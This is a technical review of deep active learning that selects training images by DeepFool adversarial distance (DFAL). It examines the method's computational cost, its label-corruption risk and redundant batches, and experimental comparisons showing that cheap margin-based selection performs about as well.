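Scoring can take more computation than training. Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, began their CIFAR-10 runs with 1,000 labelled images and trained for 10 epochs per round, so the first training run took 10,000 gradients, one per image per epoch. Scoring 10,000 candidates with DeepFool could take 30 times as many.

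Ducoffe and Precioso timed DFAL against *core-set selection*, which chooses samples so that every sample in the pool has a labelled one nearby in feature space. Choosing 10 MNIST images from a pool of 800, with 100 already labelled, took 126.5 seconds with DFAL. Core-set selection took 891.8 seconds, or 785.0 without the step that allows for outliers. DFAL scores each candidate separately, so the scoring is easy to run in parallel, and its running time doesn't grow with the labelled set.

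However, core-set selection is a slow method to compare against. The version timed against DFAL refines its answer with integer programming, while *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used only a greedy version. DFAL's time works out at 0.16 seconds per candidate, so 10,000 candidates would take 26 minutes on the same hardware.

Baselines that use the implementation in DISTIL, a software library for active learning, test neither the published ranking nor the published training set. The code runs one sample at a time on the CPU, with one backward pass per class in each iteration. Its loop over the classes should keep the nearest one, but it never updates the smallest distance found so far. Each class therefore overwrites the one before it, and every step goes toward the last class in the list. On CIFAR-10 that class is truck, or ship for images that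 the network classifies as trucks. The function also returns only the selected samples, without their adversarial copies.

### Can a copy have the wrong label?

Ducoffe and Precioso compare DFAL with CEAL, a method that also trains on pool samples labeled with the network's own confident predictions, some of which are wrong. They write that DFAL "cannot corrupt the training set", because a sample and its adversarial example share a label by definition. That is true only if the perturbation is too small to change the sample's true class, but DeepFool checks only that the predicted class has changed.

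In the earlier example of 1,000 points on a line, points up to 700 are class 0 and the rest are class 1. If the model puts its threshold after point 650 and DFAL selects point 650, the oracle returns class 0, and the copy at 651 also gets class 0. The copy's label is correct and shows that the threshold is too low. If the model instead puts its threshold correctly after point 700 and DFAL selects point 700, the copy at 701 gets class 0, which is wrong.

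An adversarial copy always lies across the model's decision boundary from the original sample. If the sample is correctly classified and the boundary is in the right place, the copy belongs to a different class, and giving it the sample's label is a mistake. This is less of a problem with images, because a network's boundary usually passes close to an image in a direction that makes no visible difference, and the network is wrong to classify the copy differently. Reusing the label becomes less safe as the network improves, as the sample becomes more ambiguous, and as the perturbation gets larger.

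A 2016 experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows the effect of perturbation length. They took trained networks and perturbed the training images with either DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method. They then trained each network for five more epochs on only the perturbed images, at half the learning rate. The table gives the test errors.

| Network and data | Clean images | DeepFool images | Fast gradient images |
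|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning on DeepFool images lowered the error in every row, though only the last drop is large, while fast gradient images always raised it. The errors listed for clean images are identical to those of the networks before fine-tuning, even though the group also ran five extra epochs on clean images. If the listed errors don't include the effect of those epochs, part of DeepFool's gain may come from longer training at a lower learning rate.

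Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the fast gradient method's failure on the size of its perturbations. To check, they fine-tuned a network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, and the larger multiples made the network less robust. They give the example of a handwritten 1 that the network classifies as a 7 after the perturbation. If the perturbation is large enough, the image really becomes a 7, and labeling it as a 1 trains the network on a wrong label.

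DFAL copies only the samples with the smallest perturbation norms, so its copies should be safer than the average DeepFool image in this experiment. But the 2016 networks trained on complete datasets with their original labels. If the oracle mislabels a sample in DFAL, the copy gets the same wrong label. A learner could discard copies with unusually long perturbations, but that would add a threshold to tune, which Ducoffe and Precioso wanted to avoid.

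### Near-duplicates in a batch

The theory of active learning mostly assumes that the learner retrains after every label. With deep networks this takes too long, and a single extra sample has little consistent effect on training, so DFAL selects the top $n$ samples in the ranking at once. Two nearly identical photographs have almost the same distance, so DFAL may select both, although the second label adds almost nothing.

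Suppose only points 100 and 900 on the line of 1,000 points are labelled, and the model puts its threshold after point 500, in the middle of the 800 places where the class could switch. The ten points nearest the threshold are 496 to 505. If all ten are class 0, 395 places remain. Labelling point 500 alone would leave 400, so the other nine labels rule out only five more. Labelling ten evenly spaced points would leave about 73 places, and labelling ten points one at a time, with a new threshold after each, would find the switch exactly.

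Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, describe the same problem as one of outdated scores. Selecting the top-ranked samples together makes sense only if the ranking would stay the same as they were added to the training set one by one. On MNIST, they found that the ranking drifted away from the original as the network was trained on more samples, especially among the highest-scoring ones.

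Kirsch and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the ranking before taking the top samples. In one version, the chance of drawing the sample with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and 10,000 candidates, the first draw has a 10% chance of taking the top sample and a 53% chance of taking one of the top 100. This version would suit DFAL because it uses only the order of the samples, and DeepFool's order is more reliable than its distances. However, Kirsch and colleagues tested their approach with uncertainty measures, not adversarial distances.

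Selecting samples with noise is also very fast. Choosing 500 from 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, the same as taking the top 500. BADGE, which clusters gradients to get a varied batch, took 409 seconds, and BatchBALD, which estimates how much the network would learn from the samples together, took more than eight hours.

Skipping the top-ranked samples may also help. In a 2025 experiment on CIFAR-10, *Robust Deep Active Learning via Distance-Measured Data Mixing and Adversarial Training* compared two ways of choosing 1,000 low-confidence images per round. Taking the least confident images gave 83.5% accuracy, while skipping the 300 least confident gave 84.11% and selected images that were more spread out in feature space. The gain is small but required no extra work.

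Redundancy also increases with batch size because the learner chooses more points before updating the model, according to *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which applies active learning to models of materials. DFAL's random draw of candidates gives some protection. If the learner draws a fifth of the pool, a given pair of near-duplicates will both be candidates only 4% of the time. Ducoffe and Precioso still suggested adding a diversity criterion to DFAL. They suspected that correlated queries explain why several methods that rank samples one by one sometimes did worse than random selection.

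### Other ways to measure closeness

Any attack that looks for short perturbations can replace DeepFool in step 3. Zhan and colleagues mention a version that uses the *basic iterative method*, which repeats the fast gradient method with small steps. Other variants change what the learner measures.

Spiegelman and colleagues' method, FVAAL, computes one gradient per candidate and moves along its sign, as the fast gradient sign method does. It finds the step size ε by binary search, starting at 0.5 and halving the remaining interval depending on whether the class changed. Reaching a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten forward passes. For 10,000 candidates, FVAAL needs 10,000 gradients and 100,000 forward passes, compared with DeepFool's 300,000 gradients.

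The binary search assumes that once the class has changed, it stays changed as ε grows. Suppose an image changes class at 0.03, returns to its original class at 0.2 and leaves it again at 0.6. The first test, at 0.5, finds no change, so the search continues only above 0.5 and reports 0.6. The learner would rank this image as far from the boundary, although it is very close.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning*, leave the sample alone and perturb the model. Their *least disagree metric* is the smallest share of the data on which the model's predictions would have to change in order to change its prediction for the sample. For a model $g$ and a sample $x_0$, it is

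$$L(g, x_0) = \inf_{h:\, h(x_0) \neq g(x_0)} \Pr_X[h(X) \neq g(X)],$$

where $h$ ranges over the other models of the same kind and $X$ is a random sample from the data.

The least disagree metric can reverse DeepFool's order. If the classifier is a threshold on a single number, the metric is the share of the data between the sample and the threshold. Suppose sample A is 1 unit from the threshold with 5% of the data in between, and sample B is 2 units away with 1% in between. DeepFool ranks A first, but the least disagree metric ranks B first. For a linear classifier through the origin in two dimensions, with the data spread evenly over a disc, the metric depends only on the angle between the sample and the boundary. Halving an image's contrast would halve its DeepFool distance but leave this angle unchanged.

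To estimate the metric for a deep network, Cho and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the last layer's weights in increasing amounts. For each noisy model that changes the prediction for $x_0$, they measure the share of a set of other samples on which its predictions differ from the original model's. The smallest share is the estimate. A few noisy models are enough to rank samples stably. They warn that the samples with the smallest values provide overlapping information. They therefore start each batch with the sample that has the smallest value, then draw the rest one at a time, favouring samples that have small values and lie far in feature space from those already chosen.

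DM2, the method in *Robust Deep Active Learning via Distance-Measured Data Mixing and Adversarial Training*, blends each pool image $x$ with a neighbour $x'$ in feature space to get $\lambda x + (1 - \lambda)x'$, and scores how uncertain the network is about the blend. If the neighbour lies across the decision boundary, the blend probably lies near it and gets a high score. The scoring needs no gradients with respect to the input, but the network may be uncertain about a blend simply because it doesn't look like a real photograph. A second version, DM2-AT, adds copies of the labelled images perturbed with the fast gradient method, which keep the oracle's label and use a default ε of 8/255. Because ε is the same for every image, some copies go well past the boundary, a problem that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identified in 2016.

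### Several copies for one label

DFAL makes one copy of each sample, while Spiegelman and colleagues make up to ten using a formal verifier called Marabou. They use Marabou to search a small box around the sample for an input that the network assigns to the class it ranked second for the original. Once Marabou finds one, they exclude a tiny region around it and search again. If the box contains no such input, they enlarge it slightly. All the copies get the label the oracle gave the original.

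This takes a lot of computation. The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 or 128 neurons, and each query could run for up to 30 minutes. With 50 new samples per round and ten copies of each, a round could take 250 hours if every query ran to its limit.

The copies may also be less varied than they look. The exclusion only requires a new copy to differ from an old one by slightly more than 0.0001 in some pixel. Spiegelman and colleagues report that, when DFAL chose the MNIST samples, verified copies were an average of 31.4 units apart in feature space, compared with 24.5 for fast gradient copies. But they averaged over all pairs of copies from 50 samples. With ten copies per sample, only about 2% of these pairs share an original, so the averages depend little on how much the copies of one sample differ from each other.

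### Why words are harder

DeepFool needs inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Pixel values come close enough, but a sentence is a sequence of words and can't be changed this way. Language models convert each word into a vector of real numbers, its *embedding*, which DeepFool can perturb, but the perturbed vector usually doesn't match any word.

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, convert the perturbed vectors back into text. The usual method is to replace each vector with that of the nearest word. If the perturbation is short, the nearest word is probably the original one, and the sentence doesn't change. If it is longer, the new word may be unrelated to the old one, since nearby embeddings don't always have similar meanings (*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade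 Deep Learning Classifiers*, 2018). The original label may then be wrong, so DFAL's practice of adding perturbed copies under that label, without further annotation, is hard to justify for text.

Ru, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space*, avoid the conversion by searching from labelled sentences to unlabelled ones. They encode each labelled sentence as a single vector with a language model such as BERT. An attack then moves the vector to the decision boundary, and they look up the real unlabelled sentences whose vectors lie nearest to that point. They add some random sentences and send those in the combined set with the most uncertain predictions to the oracle.

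The attack runs on a small batch instead of the whole pool, which saves time compared with DFAL. On four classification datasets, choosing samples with DeepFool was 14 to 52 times faster than scoring the entire pool by uncertainty, and choosing them with Carlini–Wagner was 11 to 38 times faster. DeepFool was as fast as a one-step gradient attack on three of the four datasets. That makes sense if the classifier on top of the encoder is a single linear layer, because DeepFool's first step then lands exactly on the boundary.

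*Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also perturbs BERT's vector for the whole sentence. Its attack looks for the perturbation of limited length that changes the predicted probabilities the most, which requires no label. The method then groups the perturbations into one cluster per place in the batch and queries the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster, which makes the batch varied. But the perturbations all have roughly the same length, so their norms can't show which sentences are closest to the boundary, and the clustering doesn't explicitly favour those sentences.

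## Does selecting by DeepFool distance save labels?

Ducoffe and Precioso reported in 2018 that selecting by DeepFool distance saves labels. In all six of their test settings, their method, DFAL, was more accurate with 500 labels than random selection was with 1,000. Later experiments support a weaker claim. Much of DFAL's lead comes from training on the adversarial copies, and a score computed with one forward pass usually selects samples about as well as the DeepFool norm. When researchers picked all the samples at once from a large pool, the DeepFool norm often did worse than random selection.

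### The 2018 experiments

Ducoffe and Precioso used three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, Shoe-Bag has 184,792 colour images of shoes and handbags, and their version of Quick-Draw has 444,971 doodles of cats, faces, angels and dolphins. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet5 and the larger VGG8, on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs.

They compared DFAL with random selection, core-set selection, CEAL and three other methods:

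- *Entropy selection* picks the samples whose predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes.
- *BALD* runs the network ten times with different neurons switched off at random, and picks the samples on which the runs disagree.
- *Expected gradient length* picks the samples whose labels would push the network's weights the furthest.

The table gives the test accuracy with 1,000 labels for four of the methods, and the accuracy with every training label.

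| Data and network | DFAL | Core-set | Entropy | Random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.02% | 98.03% | 96.41% | 95.31% | 99.04% |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 98.59% | 97.88% | 94.60% | 94.46% | 98.98% |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 99.10% | 99.25% | 98.98% | 98.07% | 99.70% |
| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 99.50% | 99.12% | 83.75% | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 91.09% | 90.53% | 89.09% | 89.42% | 95.46% |
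| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 93.91% | 92.62% | 91.03% | 89.94% | 96.75% |

DFAL beat random selection by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. It beat core-set selection in four rows and lost narrowly in the other two. Entropy selection did worse than random in two rows, which Ducoffe and Precioso attribute to batches of similar samples.

They also counted the labels each method needed to match a network trained on the whole dataset:

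| Data and network | DFAL | Core-set | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 1,210 | 1,810 | over 6,000 (CEAL) |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 980 | 1,270 | 2,800 (entropy) |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 1,070 | 860 | 1,130 (CEAL) |
| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 530 | 400 | 580 (CEAL) |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 7,470 | at least 8,590 | at least 10,590 (entropy) |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 4,810 | at least 6,750 | 5,590 (BALD) |

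To match core-set selection's accuracy on MNIST, DFAL needed a third fewer labels with LeNet5 and about a quarter fewer with VGG8. On Shoe-Bag, it needed 24% more with LeNet5 and 33% more with VGG8. Ducoffe and Precioso counted accuracies within half a percentage point as a match. With VGG8 on MNIST, for example, they counted DFAL as matching 98.98% after 980 labels, although its accuracy was still 98.59% after 1,000. That tolerance is large for MNIST, where losing half a point of accuracy raises LeNet5's error rate from 0.96% to 1.46%.

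That count leaves out random selection, but the accuracies at 500 and 1,000 labels allow a rough comparison. DFAL with 500 labels beat random selection with 1,000 in every setting, by between 0.2 points (Quick-Draw with LeNet5) and 2.4 points (MNIST with VGG8). But DFAL with 500 labels was also training on nearly 1,000 images, because a copy of each queried sample was added to the training set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DFAL did better because it chose better samples or because it trained on more images per label.

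DFAL did worse than random selection in one of 24 comparisons, although Ducoffe and Precioso wrote that it was "always better than random". In that comparison, LeNet5 with 100 labels on Shoe-Bag reached 94.62% accuracy with DFAL and 95.50% with random selection, a gap of about 35 of the 4,000 test images.

Some of the results for the competing methods also look wrong. Random selection on Shoe-Bag with LeNet5 has an accuracy of exactly 98.07% at 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, and entropy selection with VGG8 has exactly 83.75% at all four label counts. Averages of five runs would hardly ever match to the second decimal while the training set doubles. If those runs stopped early, those methods' true accuracies at 1,000 labels may be higher, and DFAL's lead on Shoe-Bag smaller.

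### Training a different network on the same samples

DFAL picks samples near one network's decision boundary, but people often change the network later in a project. Ducoffe and Precioso expected the samples to stay useful, because adversarial examples computed against one network often fool others, which suggests the networks' boundaries lie close together. They tested this by selecting 1,000 samples with one of their two networks and training the other on them.

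Samples chosen by DFAL gave higher accuracy than random ones in five of the six tests, by 0.7 to 3.3 points, and also beat core-set selection in those five. On MNIST, for example, VGG8 reached 97.80% on samples chosen with LeNet5, 98.59% on samples chosen with VGG8 itself, and 94.46% on random ones. The exception was LeNet5 on Quick-Draw, which reached 89.23% on samples chosen with VGG8. That was below the 89.42% it reached on random samples and 1.9 points below its result on samples chosen with LeNet5 itself. Ducoffe and Precioso guess that LeNet5 has a smoother boundary than VGG8 on Quick-Draw. They infer that samples chosen with VGG8 should help LeNet5 but not the reverse, but their Quick-Draw results show the opposite.

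### Better samples or more images?

To separate the effects of DFAL's two parts, Spiegelman and colleagues ran it with and without the copies. They measured the *area under the budget curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of labels. This area is roughly the average accuracy over the whole run, so a difference of 0.01 is about one percentage point. Each result is the mean of five runs of 20 rounds, with 50 labels per round on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 per round on CIFAR-10.

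| Selection | Copies per label | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.808 | 0.720 | 0.371 |
| DFAL | none | 0.836 | 0.716 | 0.366 |
| DFAL | one, from DeepFool | 0.855 | 0.753 | 0.377 |
| Random | up to 10, fast gradient | 0.852 | 0.758 | 0.370 |
| DFAL | one from DeepFool, up to 9 fast gradient | 0.872 | 0.768 | 0.366 |

Without copies, DFAL beat random selection by 2.8 points on MNIST and trailed it by 0.4 on each of the other datasets. Adding one copy per label gained 2.0 points on MNIST, 3.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. All of DFAL's advantage over random selection on Fashion-MNIST therefore came from the copies.

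Random selection with up to ten fast gradient copies per label nearly caught up with the standard version of DFAL on MNIST and passed it on Fashion-MNIST. When both methods used about ten copies per label, DFAL was ahead by 2.0 points on MNIST and 1.1 on Fashion-MNIST, so choosing samples near the boundary may help more when the network also trains on their copies. Spiegelman and colleagues didn't test random selection with one DeepFool copy per label, which would show most directly what DFAL's ranking adds.

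The networks in this experiment were tiny and averaged under 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Spiegelman and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results without copies as noisy and the methods as roughly equivalent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with few labels, but weak evidence about modern image classifiers.

### DeepFool against the probability margin

DFAL without its copies does better with larger networks and more labels. In *Robust Active Learning*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) compared 11 ways of choosing samples and left out DFAL's copies to make the comparison fair. They ran each experiment three times, with budgets of 5,000 labels on MNIST, 6,000 on Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 25,000 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "margin" means choosing the samples with the smallest gap between the two highest predicted probabilities.

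| Data and network | DFAL, no copies | Margin | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.45% | 99.63% | 98.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.73% | 87.86% | 85.73% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 90.61% | 90.95% | 87.53% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.25% | 93.09% | 91.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.36% | 94.51% | 92.23% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 94.38% | 94.53% | 92.27% |

DFAL beat random selection in every row, by two to three points in all but the first. Selecting by probability margin did slightly better than DFAL in five of the six rows, and it needs only a forward pass per sample. Ducoffe and Precioso left this method out of their comparison, although it takes the least compute of any way to look for samples near the boundary.

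In this test, Guo and colleagues followed the original code and let DFAL choose only from a random draw ten times the size of the batch. With 500 labels per round on CIFAR-10, it ranked 5,000 images out of as many as 49,000. DFAL might have done better with the whole pool, but a larger draw could also have hurt it, because a small draw protects it from picking many similar samples.

Zhan and colleagues made a broader comparison of 19 methods on ten datasets with a ResNet-18. They describe DFAL but tested a variant that replaces DeepFool with the basic iterative method and also trains on adversarial copies. On CIFAR-10, the variant's average accuracy over the labelling budget was 80.0%, compared with 79.7% for random selection and 81.5% for the probability margin. On MNIST the three averages were 96.8%, 95.7% and 97.3%. The variant scored 84.4% on Fashion-MNIST, against 84.3% for the margin,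 but was 2.8 points behind the margin on a dataset of chest X-rays. It did not finish on EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) or Tiny ImageNet, because computing a perturbation for every unlabelled sample in every round took too long.

Zhan and colleagues found that choosing uncertain samples generally gave one to three points more than random selection on their standard image datasets. None of the uncertainty methods did significantly better than the others in paired tests. They ran each experiment three times, so differences of a few tenths of a point, like those between DFAL and the margin in Guo and colleagues' study, are probably too small to rank the methods. The gap between either method and random selection is much larger.

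Together these results suggest that choosing samples near the boundary saves labels with medium budgets, but that the savings don't come from DeepFool's more compute-intensive estimate of the distance.

### Choosing all the samples at once

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021), Yu, Zeng and colleagues got a very different result on MNIST with a LeNet. They chose up to 1,000 images, by DeepFool norm or at random, from pools of different sizes. The table gives the test accuracy with 1,000 labels.

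| Images in the pool | Share of the pool labelled | DFAL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 1.8% | 80.6% | 96.0% |
| 30,000 | 3.3% | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90.1% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| 2,500 | 40% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 1,500 | 67% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that DFAL can help when the pool is small. A simpler explanation is that DFAL has less choice in a small pool. A method that labels two thirds of its pool selects nearly the same samples whatever score it uses, so its accuracy must approach that of random selection.

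They attribute the losses with large pools to class imbalance. Handwritten 4s are easy to attack, so most of the images with small DeepFool perturbations were 4s, and the training set had too few of the other digits. A random sample of 1,000 images would have included about 100 of each digit.

The size of the pool can't be the whole explanation, though. In Spiegelman and colleagues' experiment, DFAL took the closest 50 of 10,000 candidates in each round, a stricter choice than 1,000 out of 55,000, and it still beat random selection on MNIST without copies. Retraining probably accounts for much of the difference. Spiegelman and colleagues retrained the network after every 50 labels. The procedure that Yu and colleagues describe trains a classifier, uses it to choose samples, and trains another classifier on them, with no further rounds. If the 4s lie closest to the first classifier's boundary,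 they fill the training set. Retraining after every 50 labels changes the boundary, so the kinds of digit just added may no longer be the closest.

Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sampling near the boundary, though their own MNIST results seem to contradict it. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class 1, so that the ideal boundary is where $\eta(x) = 1/2$. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier estimates $\eta(x)$ by averaging the labels of the closest training samples, and it gives the right answer whenever its error is smaller than $|\eta(x) - 1/2|$. The estimate therefore has to be more accurate near the boundary, which takes more training samples. Yu and colleagues consider training samples with density proportional to $1/|\eta(x) - 1/2|^\beta$, and argue that the region where the classifier is right grows as β increases and concentrates the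 samples closer to the boundary.

In this argument, the samples are concentrated around the entire ideal boundary. DFAL can use only the current model's boundary, and selecting the samples with the smallest perturbation norms can concentrate them near the part of that boundary next to a single class. The theorem does not address either problem.

### Discarding samples that already have labels

Researchers have tested DeepFool more often in a related task, *one-shot subset selection*, where every sample already has a label and the aim is to save training time by discarding most of the data. The usual approach is to train a network on everything, score the samples once, and train a new network on the best-scoring ones. This saves no labels, but the results still help in judging DFAL, because the scoring network has a much better decision boundary than an active learner's early networks. If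 a bad early boundary were DFAL's only problem, DeepFool should do well on this task.

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) presents DeepFool as one of the two main methods based on the decision boundary, and claims that it often beats geometric methods that ignore the boundary. The results only partly support this claim. The table compares the DeepFool results in *SubZeroCore* (2025) with the random selection results in *Contributing Dimension Structure of Deep Feature for Coreset Selection* (2024), both on CIFAR-10.

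| Images kept | DeepFool | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| 500 (1%) | 35.0% | 39.3% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 74.0% | 74.7% |

DeepFool never beat random selection in this range, and trailed it by four to five points in the middle. The two columns come from different papers, so differences in training could explain a point or two of the gap. The spread between runs is also large, at 3.2 points for DeepFool with 2,500 images.

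Other methods in the *SubZeroCore* comparison did better with small subsets. With 5,000 images, greedy core-set selection reached 81.6%. DeepFool caught up only with large subsets. With half of the dataset, it reached 94.6%, compared with 94.3% for greedy core-set selection and 96.0% for training on everything. It also beat *herding*, which picks samples whose average features match those of the whole dataset, by 5.6 points. The survey's claim fits cases like this, where a subset of 25,000 images has room for many ordinary samples as well as those near the boundary, unlike a subset of 500.

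Entropy selection has the same weakness on ImageNet. With the smallest subset tested, *Selection via Proxy* (2019) reports an error rate of 34.9% for entropy selection and 32.2% for random selection. With the largest subset, the rates were nearly equal, at 25.9% and 25.8%. Choosing images that the network had learned and then forgotten during training beat random selection at all three subset sizes.

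One fix is to select samples at a range of distances instead of taking only the nearest. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes BoundarySet-CCS, which counts how many steps an attack needs to change each sample's predicted class, groups the samples into bands by that count, and spreads the budget over the bands. DFAL could easily do the same by dividing its labels among several ranges of DeepFool norm.

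The strongest baseline may be random selection with *soft labels*, which give a probability for every class. When Mohanty et al. (2026) trained on soft labels in *Rethinking Coreset Selection*, all the selection methods improved, and random selection did as well as the others or better. An active learner can't easily get soft labels, since they normally come from a network already trained on a lot of labelled data, and human annotators name only one class.

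*Active Learning is a Strong Baseline for Data Subset Selection* applies ordinary active learning algorithms to data that already have labels. Its conclusion fits the MNIST experiments, where choosing samples in rounds worked better than choosing them all at once.

### Small budgets

Selecting uncertain samples seems to beat random selection only once there are enough labels. In Ducoffe and Precioso's experiments on MNIST with LeNet5, entropy selection reached 57.96% accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 77.56% for random selection. With 1,000 labels, entropy selection was ahead by 1.1 points. DFAL was more accurate than random selection at 100 labels in five of the six settings, so the perturbed copies it adds to the training set, or its small batches of about ten queries, may have helped. Yu and colleagues' version reached only 44.6% with 100 labels from the full pool, compared with 81.7%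 for random selection.

With ten examples per class, much of the network's boundary is probably in the wrong place, so samples that cover the main varieties in the data are a safer choice. Some methods for small budgets, such as ProbCover, ignore uncertainty and pick samples to represent as much of the data as possible.

Batch size seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhan and colleagues ran entropy selection on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and got similar results. But these batches are all large and the experiment doesn't include DFAL, so it doesn't show how selecting 10 samples per round compares with selecting 1,000 in a single round.

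### Training time and tuning

How a network trains can matter more than which samples it trains on. When Zhan and colleagues trained for more epochs per round on CIFAR-10, random selection's average accuracy over the budget rose from about 66% to 80%. This 14-point gain was several times any uncertainty method's gain over random selection. The benefit of choosing samples also depended on training time, and entropy selection had its clearest lead, about 1.5 points, at 30 epochs. Spiegelman and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs per round, which may have been too few for selection to show its full effect.

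Tuning also uses labels, which experiments usually leave out of the labelling budget. Guo and colleagues set aside half of each test set to tune their networks. For MNIST that is 5,000 labelled images, as many as the learner was allowed to request in the whole run. Someone with only 5,000 labels would have to tune with some of them or not tune at all.

In their results, a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 90.65% accuracy, while one trained on at most half as many images, selected at random, reached 92.23%. Random selection can't make up for at least 25,000 missing images, so the two networks must have been trained with different settings. Comparisons between methods in the same table are still fair, but any claim that active learning "matches full-data accuracy" depends on how well the full-data network was trained.

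### Accuracy under attack

Ducoffe and Precioso hoped that training on adversarial copies would make the network more robust as well as more accurate. Guo and colleagues discarded the copies, so they didn't test this directly, but they measured how the choice of samples affects robustness by attacking each trained network. With ordinary training, the networks correctly classified at most 0.20% of the perturbed images for all 11 selection methods, including DFAL.

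They then replaced every labelled image during training with an adversarially perturbed version of it. This made the networks much more robust, and random selection was now the best method on every dataset, since even the methods that beat it on clean accuracy were less accurate under attack. All 180 statistical tests, covering ten rival methods, six combinations of data and network and three attacks, favoured random selection with p-values below 0.01. These p-values are probably too small, because Guo and colleagues seem to have compared the methods round by round, and the training set in each round contains all of the previous round's samples. But the result was so consistent that its direction is hard to doubt.

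Their explanation is that the selected samples are unrepresentative. On SVHN, they measured how much the entropy of each method's samples differed from that of the whole pool, and correlated this with the robustness of the resulting networks. The correlation averaged −0.65 over the 18 rounds, so methods with more unusual samples tended to produce less robust networks. They used this finding to design a method that picks samples with the same distribution of entropy as the pool, and its networks were up to 3.84 points more robust than those trained on randomly selected samples. There is therefore little reason to choose training samples by DeepFool norm to make a network resist attacks, even though DeepFool is itself an attack.

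### Pretrained networks

None of these DFAL experiments started from a pretrained network, although starting from one is now a common way to train an image classifier with few labels. Such a network has already learned useful features from a large dataset, so the labels are needed only to adapt it to a new task.

DeepFool can't choose the first samples in that situation. The network has features but no classifier for the new classes, so there is no decision boundary to attack. Lu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Matters*, look for boundary samples in the feature space instead, and choose all of them before anyone labels anything. Their method, BiLAF, works in steps:

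1. Choose some central samples that cover the feature space, and assign every other sample to the nearest centre.
2. Remove the samples on the sparse outer edge of each cluster, which are likely to be outliers.
3. Give each remaining sample a boundary score, and pick the one with the lowest score.
4. Remove that sample's nearest neighbours from the candidates, and repeat from step 3 until the budget for the cluster runs out.

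For a sample $x$, let $d$ be its average distance to the samples in its own cluster and $D_l$ its distance to the centre of another cluster $l$. The boundary score is the smallest value over all other clusters of

$$\frac{D_l - d}{\max(D_l, d)}.$$

A sample with $d = 1.0$ and its nearest rival centre at 1.1 has a score of 0.09, while one with $d = 0.5$ and a rival centre at 1.5 has a score of 0.67. The method would pick the first sample. It also adds a penalty each time it picks a sample facing the same rival cluster, so that the samples don't all come from one part of the boundary.

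Lu and colleagues report that BiLAF gains nearly 3% on CIFAR-100 and about 1% on ImageNet over ActiveFT, the best previous method. BiLAF also uses ActiveFT to choose its central samples, so the gain probably comes from adding boundary samples to a set that already covers the data. They point out that methods aimed only at coverage pick increasingly redundant samples as the budget grows, which leaves room for boundary samples to help. BiLAF's additional steps also deal with outliers, near-duplicates and crowding on one class, which were among DFAL's problems and which selecting the samples with the smallest DeepFool norms does not address.

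DeepFool could still rank samples in later rounds, after a pretrained network has been trained on its first labels. Zhan and colleagues tested pretraining with other selection methods, which gives some idea of what to expect. On MNIST, starting from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 made the methods more accurate overall but, with one exception, left their ranking unchanged. Pretraining mattered far more on Waterbird, where most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Without pretraining, the network relied on the background, and adding more selected samples sometimes lowered its accuracy. The same selection methods behaved normally when the network was pretrained. DeepFool distances measured on the network without pretraining would presumably have had the same fault, since they would measure how easily a change to the background changes the prediction.

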